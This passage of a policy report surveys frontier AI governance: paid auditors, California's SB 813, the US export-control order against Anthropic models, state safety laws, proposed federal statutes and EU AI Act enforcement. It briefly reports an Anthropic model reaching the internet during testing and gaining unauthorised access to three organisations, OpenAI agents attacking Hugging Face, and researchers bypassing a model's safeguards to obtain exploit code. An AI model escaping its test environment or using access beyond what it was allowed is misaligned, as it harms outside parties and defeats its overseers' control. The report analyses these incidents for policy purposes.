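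Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The safety of an AI model is also much harder to measure than smoke, which makes the problem worse for AI because a lenient auditor would have more room to give a favourable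 judgment that nobody could prove wrong.

### What happened to SB 813

California came closest to adopting this approach. An early version of its bill SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state's attorney general designate private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence to overturn that presumption. This was weaker than Ball's full protection but still a substantial reward for joining.

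The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, no longer included the reward. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. This stops a company from paying more for a favorable result, but a verifier could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business.

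Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verification, sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. Fathom got the institution it wanted, but without the incentive meant to make developers use it. Insurers or large customers may supply another incentive by asking for verification. A separate California law, AB 1405, sets standards for AI auditors and creates a register of them, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

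Illinois went further in July by requiring annual audits of major frontier developers. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law relies on a profession that does not yet exist. One reason for the shortage, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), is that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. Licensing can show that auditors are honest and competent by current standards, but it can't provide the science they need to assess AI safety.

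### The comparison with stockbrokers

Supporters of licensed oversight often cite American securities regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit, regulates thousands of brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. FINRA writes detailed rules, inspects firms and punishes those that break them.

| | Ball's proposal | SB 813 as signed | FINRA |
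|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | No | No | Yes, if they deal in securities with the public |
| Can they choose their overseer? | Yes | Yes | Almost never |
| Who controls the overseer's rules? | The overseer, subject to licence reviews | The verifier, within the agency's criteria | FINRA, but the SEC must approve most changes |
| What can the overseer do to a company? | Withdraw its protection from lawsuits | Issue an unfavourable assessment | Fine, suspend or expel it |

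FINRA can enforce its rules because a broker it expels generally can't keep dealing with the public, whereas a developer that lost its certificate under either AI scheme could keep selling its models. FINRA also has no close rival, so brokers can't switch to a more lenient overseer.

Even so, private oversight of brokers failed badly in the 1990s. Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices for many popular shares. This suggested that dealers were tacitly keeping the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, over which dealers had too much influence, had failed to police them. The SEC censured the organisation, which agreed to restructure and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. The private regulator improved because the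 SEC had the evidence and power to force it to. Christie and Schultz could find the problem because researchers had access to Nasdaq's price quotes, whereas most of the evidence about frontier AI stays inside the companies.

### Expertise, speed and legitimacy

The case for private governance begins with how little anyone knows about governing AI. In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that governments should avoid making rules for objectives they can't yet define. He reasons that a state needs slow procedures because it can imprison people who disobey, while private bodies lack that power and so can experiment and change course quickly. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, adds that even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, so it can test a safeguard and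 measure the results better than many state governments could.

Frazier admits that companies may hide experiments whose results would be good for the public but bad for business. A more basic problem is that Frazier relies on customers to reward companies with good rules. Customers can leave a chatbot that treats them badly, but the victim of a cyberattack carried out with someone else's AI never chose the product and can't punish the company by leaving.

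Private overseers can also work across borders more easily than government agencies. In shipping, for example, private classification societies have long inspected vessels around the world, and many governments accept their certificates. But shipowners choose and pay the societies, and the tanker *Erika* broke up off the coast of France in 1999 despite holding a certificate from one of them. The European Union then tightened its control of the societies that inspect ships on its members' behalf. Hadfield and Freedman suggest in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that countries could likewise admit AI products checked by a verifier licensed anywhere in a trusted network. This would help countries that lack their own experts, provided the licensing governments were strict.

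Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, nevertheless reject purely private governance. They distinguish a technical deficit, in which governments know too little about AI, from a democratic deficit, in which companies make choices about values on everyone's behalf. Private expertise can help with the technical deficit but does not give a company the right to decide which risks the public should bear. In their view, only governments can set minimum standards for everyone, decide who is liable for harm and license the overseers.

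Anton Leicht, in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, doubts that even licensed overseers would be enough. Leicht argues that protection from lawsuits attracts developers only while liability law remains unpredictable, so supporters of the scheme have a reason to leave that law unreformed. Officials who delegate oversight may also lose the expertise to tell whether it is working. The penalties come mostly after the damage, so they may not deter people who expect their next model to transform the world.

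The loss of expertise isn't inevitable, since the SEC has supervised private regulators for decades while keeping its own experts. Leicht's point about timing is harder to answer with certificates and lawsuits alone. Hadfield has proposed a government register that would work sooner. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, and business customers would have to check the registration before using one. If officials learned of a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and quickly halt the model's commercial use. The register would not stop a company from training the model or testing it internally, and the Hugging Face attack began during internal testing.

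## How the United States controls AI developers

No federal statute requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model. But in the summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI held back a third at the administration's informal request. Three states have passed binding safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress has not.

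### The voluntary testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary programme for models that are unusually good at hacking. The programme works as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
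2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day period comes before the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify. The order also states that it should not be read as a mandatory licence, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

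An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after David Sacks, its former AI czar, and other technology leaders objected, according to Lawfare. One worry was that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but has not published it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that companies submit closed models for review on agreed security terms, and that the framework places no limits on open models after release. It therefore does not restrict the best Chinese open-weight models. In November the administration declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite their September agreement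 (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

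On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either of two Anthropic models, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone's access to both models.

The department had often used such letters to stop specific sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Export rules let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

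Export controls on access to AI models are legally vulnerable because using a model may not count as an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this rule fits a model's weights well, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, since they only send requests over the internet and get answers. A control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's staff but almost none of its customers.

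The government could reply that some answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for building an attack tool, or that foreign labs can copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds these arguments strained. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, to justify restricting people from every country. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The November rule on rented chips avoids this difficulty by requiring a licence to ship the chips.

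A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may never rule on whether they were lawful.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had its best product at stake, but Amazon and the government both had the original findings and could have contradicted it.

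To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

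*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, help from its own staff and a share of its compute.

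The order clearly affected both when Anthropic offered a model and what safeguards the model had. It is doubtful that the order made anyone safer, because if weaker models could do the same work, an attacker could use one of those instead.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. After previewing the model for the government, it instead gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for this, but it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days later, on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

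OpenAI faced no public order, and might not have faced one even if it had refused. But it agreed two weeks after Anthropic lost two models overnight.

Two people told CNBC that the administration also began that month to dictate which organisations could use new models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

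### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, and makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner argues that the steps together let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, though no single step created a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

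According to Sacks's account of the Anthropic dispute, the government issued a compulsory order after Anthropic refused a request. If he is right, other developers have good reason to treat the next request as mandatory.

Still, a licensing system normally requires approval for every product, and only two cases here are public, one of which concerned a model already on the market. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials now approve each release. The system is also narrower than "licensing" suggests, because it affects who can use a finished model and when, but gives the government no say over what a company trains or how it uses a model internally.

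One can support government review of AI models and still oppose executive discretion over it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that checking powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that the government has not published how it chooses who gets early access. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party a new model before an election and denying it to the other, or delaying one company's model while letting a rival's go ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. The testers have also become less independent. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

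Supporters of discretion can point to its speed, since Congress could not have responded to the Amazon findings in three days. A statute can also allow a fast response if it gives an agency emergency powers in advance. The Federal Aviation Administration has such powers over the certificates that airlines and aircraft makers need.

| | Commerce's order against Anthropic | An FAA emergency order against a certificate |
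|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Immediate |
| Reasons | No details of the danger in the letter | The FAA must tell the company its reasons |
| Appeal | Very limited court review | A separate safety board, then a federal court |
| Durability | The department can lift or reimpose it, and a new president can abandon the policy | The power lasts until Congress changes the law |

Export controls and airline regulation differ most in the appeals they allow. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review of agency actions, so a company is left mainly with claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. An airline that loses its certificate in an emergency can ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

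Officials who act at their own discretion also tend to use crude measures. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the government has no standard way to evaluate these risks and no proportionate remedies for those it finds. With a suitable statute, it could have ordered Anthropic to block one technique within a few days and left the models running.

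### State safety laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

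SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal officials or to people with authority inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs after communicating with METR would probably need to rely on another law.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires annual outside audits, unlike the other two laws.

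Fines of this size will not deter a frontier developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws matter more for making a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks California law, when before it would only have faced criticism. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Neither California nor New York can use these laws to block a release.

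### Federal attempts to block state laws

AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried repeatedly to replace or suspend state rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, predicted that Colorado and California would be the main targets.

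A president cannot override a state law by executive order. Federal law can override state law (preemption) only through a statute or a valid regulation made under one, and Congress has passed almost nothing on frontier AI for a state law to conflict with. The Justice Department could instead argue that California unfairly burdens companies elsewhere in the country. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, including those raised in other states. Unless Congress acts or a court intervenes, all three state safety laws stand. The threat to funding may still discourage other states from passing their own.

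### Plans for a federal statute

In June, days before it lost its two models, Anthropic proposed a federal law in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The law would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Training compute is roughly six times the number of learned values in the model multiplied by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion learned values trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above Anthropic's proposed threshold but below California's.

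Outside evaluators would examine each developer's work on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic's summary does not specify a percentage, but even 1% of the company's own revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $680 million, hundreds of times New York's maximum fine.

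Amodei compares this plan to aviation safety regulation in an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and can ground it later. Amodei wants a similar power to stop or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. This power would be limited to the four dangers and include protection against political favouritism.

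The comparison with aviation is more helpful for understanding regulators' powers than for designing safety tests. Engineers know what forces a wing must withstand, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, or trick into bypassing its safeguards. A rule that banned every model with a known jailbreak would ban them all. The company has therefore proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the June order would score very low on added ability.

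Aviation also shows how certification can fail. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency then grounded the plane for 20 months. Amodei would allow either a public agency or government-authorised private bodies to test models, and those private bodies would need close supervision for the same reason.

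A larger difference is that an airliner mostly endangers people once it flies, while an AI model can do harm during development. Anthropic's plan covers loss of control and automated research, but the power to block applies only to deployment. Unless the law counted a company's own use as deployment, a developer could use a dangerous model internally to build the next one.

OpenAI's June blueprint also calls for a federal framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis. Anthropic accepts a legal power to stop a release, even after the government used a rougher version of that power against it. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it asked for a repeatable process and warned that delayed access keeps the best tools from people defending computer systems.

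In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have worked on a joint draft bill. Obernolte has long wanted one national standard in place of differing state laws, while Trahan voted with the other House Democrats against the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium, so a text they both supported would be a serious candidate for a compromise. Conner describes two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the problem. If a law lets the president restrict a model, he wants it to make the restriction temporary, require disclosure, and allow courts, and perhaps Congress, to reverse the restriction.

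Any licensing law would probably also face a free-speech challenge. The courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building in constitutional protections whatever the answer. In a useful precedent from 1965, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court to justify a ban. A similar duty for AI regulators would have given Anthropic a hearing in June.

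### Why Congress has not acted

The main obstacle to a federal AI law is preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. Companies want one national rule, but supporters of state laws will give those up only for a federal law of similar strength. Anthropic also opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and would leave states free to regulate matters outside it, such as child safety. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against suspending state laws suggests that a suspension with no federal replacement has almost no chance of passing.

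A stronger bill would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so one party can rarely pass them alone. The president prefers self-regulation and could veto the bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. AI companies' campaign spending also puts pressure on members of Congress.

Members of the president's party also have little reason to investigate a system that he controls. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to demand answers, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. But the administration does not have to reply, and the majority party decides which hearings committees hold. Conner suggests that the next Congress should take up the issue if this one will not. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors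 will have to reintroduce it.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

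The suit is ambitious because it targets AI development itself, which the federal framework and the state laws leave largely to the companies. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, and a practice can be unfair even if no other statute forbids it. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice.

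The plaintiffs will find it much harder to win a halt. California's legislature has considered frontier AI and chosen to require disclosure, so the judge would have to forbid something that lawmakers deliberately allowed. The state's courts also often refuse to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but they do not prove that any particular model will cause harm. If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about those risks, which could be valuable even without a halt.

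## The European Union's rules for AI models and how the Commission enforces them

The European Union has passed a binding law on frontier AI, which the US Congress has not yet done. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, is now questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations.

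### Which models the Act covers

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses training compute as a first guide, according to its *General FAQ*. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold might still not count if it only transcribes speech, and one below it might count if its abilities are very broad.

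The Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Selling access over the internet, publishing the weights for download and building the model into an app all count as offering it. The Act calls the responsible company the model's provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the changes take more than a third of the compute used for the original.

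Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do widespread damage in the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The main test is the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

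By a rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of a model's parameters (its learned values) times the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) when the model processes the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter, which gives the factor of six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

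| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Below both thresholds |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose model |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model with presumed systemic risk |

The smallest model is one of the Commission's examples, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The largest would fall under the EU's strictest rules but not under California's SB 53, whose threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

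Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was among the best open-weight models of its time, but its training took only about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Better training methods also let developers match older models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a company could match the 200-billion-parameter model two years later with about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

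The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It must also update the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but it had not done so by July 2026.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should therefore be exempt from the stricter duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, those duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a failed argument does not delay them.

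### What providers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties for general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists the additional duties for models with systemic risk. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties because anyone can inspect much of what the documentation would cover.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Open-source models without systemic risk | All models with systemic risk |
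|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explain the model to companies that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards | No | No | Yes |
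| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | No | No | Yes |

Most of the general duties concern disclosure. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also make the model safer, a requirement that goes further than the state laws in California and New York. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

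The provider of a model makes the first judgment about its safety, and the Commission can challenge that judgment afterwards. The Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or require a licence before a model is released. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### The code of practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives engineers little practical guidance, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after a long dispute over its wording. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

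A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each new model no later than the model's release. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the company's model.

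Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others signed the code of practice, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

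Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it is obeying the Act. A company that does not sign must prove that its own methods are adequate, and Christoph notes that it can expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

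The code has more force than the promises companies made to the White House or at the Seoul summit, because the Act binds a company whether or not it signs the code. Meta, for example, could refuse to sign but still has to meet the duties the code explains.

But signatories decide what level of risk they will accept, and must justify it to the AI Office. A company could set a lenient standard and follow it. The code's effect on safety therefore depends on whether the AI Office can recognise a weak justification and is willing to reject it.

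### How a case moves from questions to a fine

The Commission enforces the model rules itself. Christoph considers this an advantage over the GDPR, whose enforcement depends on national authorities with uneven resources. The AI Office investigates, and the Commission takes the formal decisions. A full case could proceed as follows:

1. **Request for information.** The AI Office asks the provider for documents and answers. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers.
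2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. **Measures.** The Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. It can also have the provider restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Formal proceedings.** The Commission opens a case that could end in a fine. It sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply.
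5. **Fine.** If the Commission finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or through negligence, it can impose a fine.
6. **Appeal.** The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission can skip steps or take them in a different order. For example, it could open formal proceedings straight after a request for information and test the model later. A provider can end some disputes early by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding.

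The Commission has unusually strong power to evaluate models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which set out the procedure in July, lets it demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. This can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would let the provider watch the tests. Unlike METR, which needs Anthropic's consent for its access to the company, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

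The Commission can block a model from the EU market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests that the provider has broken the law. A company might challenge this power in court, since the parts of the Act that the regulation cites authorise the Commission to set detailed procedures but do not mention emergency bans.

A company can appeal to the EU's General Court, usually within about two months of the decision, and then to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. They can also annul an unlawful order restricting a model. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, so the company would need to ask the court to suspend it. It would still have far more protection than Anthropic had against the US Commerce Department's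 order in June.

These protections take time. The best indication of how long an AI case might last comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If an AI case took as long, a developer that released a new model every four months would release six more before the Commission reached a decision on the first.

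### Whether a $2 billion fine would deter

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the Act sets the same maximum for all breaches by model providers.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, 3% of which is $2.04 billion. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

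Because the limit on fines depends on the previous year's turnover, it lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter only matched its third, its turnover for the year would be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion.

Even $2.04 billion is only 11 days' revenue at the third-quarter rate. A fine of that size is about 680 times New York's maximum for repeated violations. It is easily enough to deter a company from skipping a test to save a few million dollars, but it may not be enough to make a company delay an important model.

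Suppose Anthropic had to delay a release by six weeks to comply with the Act, a period in which it would normally take in about $7.8 billion. If it were certain to receive the maximum fine, breaking the law would be cheaper only if the delay lost it more than 26% of that revenue. If the chance of the maximum fine were only 30%, the expected penalty would be about $610 million, and breaking the law would be cheaper if the delay lost it more than about 8%. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate, so a company could reasonably expect to pay less than the maximum.

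Losing access to European customers would cost a company more than a fine. If they provided 15% of Anthropic's revenue, for example, a year-long ban would cost the company about $10 billion, five times the maximum fine. But a ban would also take a useful model away from European businesses and people defending computer systems, so the Commission would probably reserve it for serious cases. A ban would not stop a company from training its next model in the United States.

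### The first case

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office its first major test. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity,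 safety and copyright, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies that received them.

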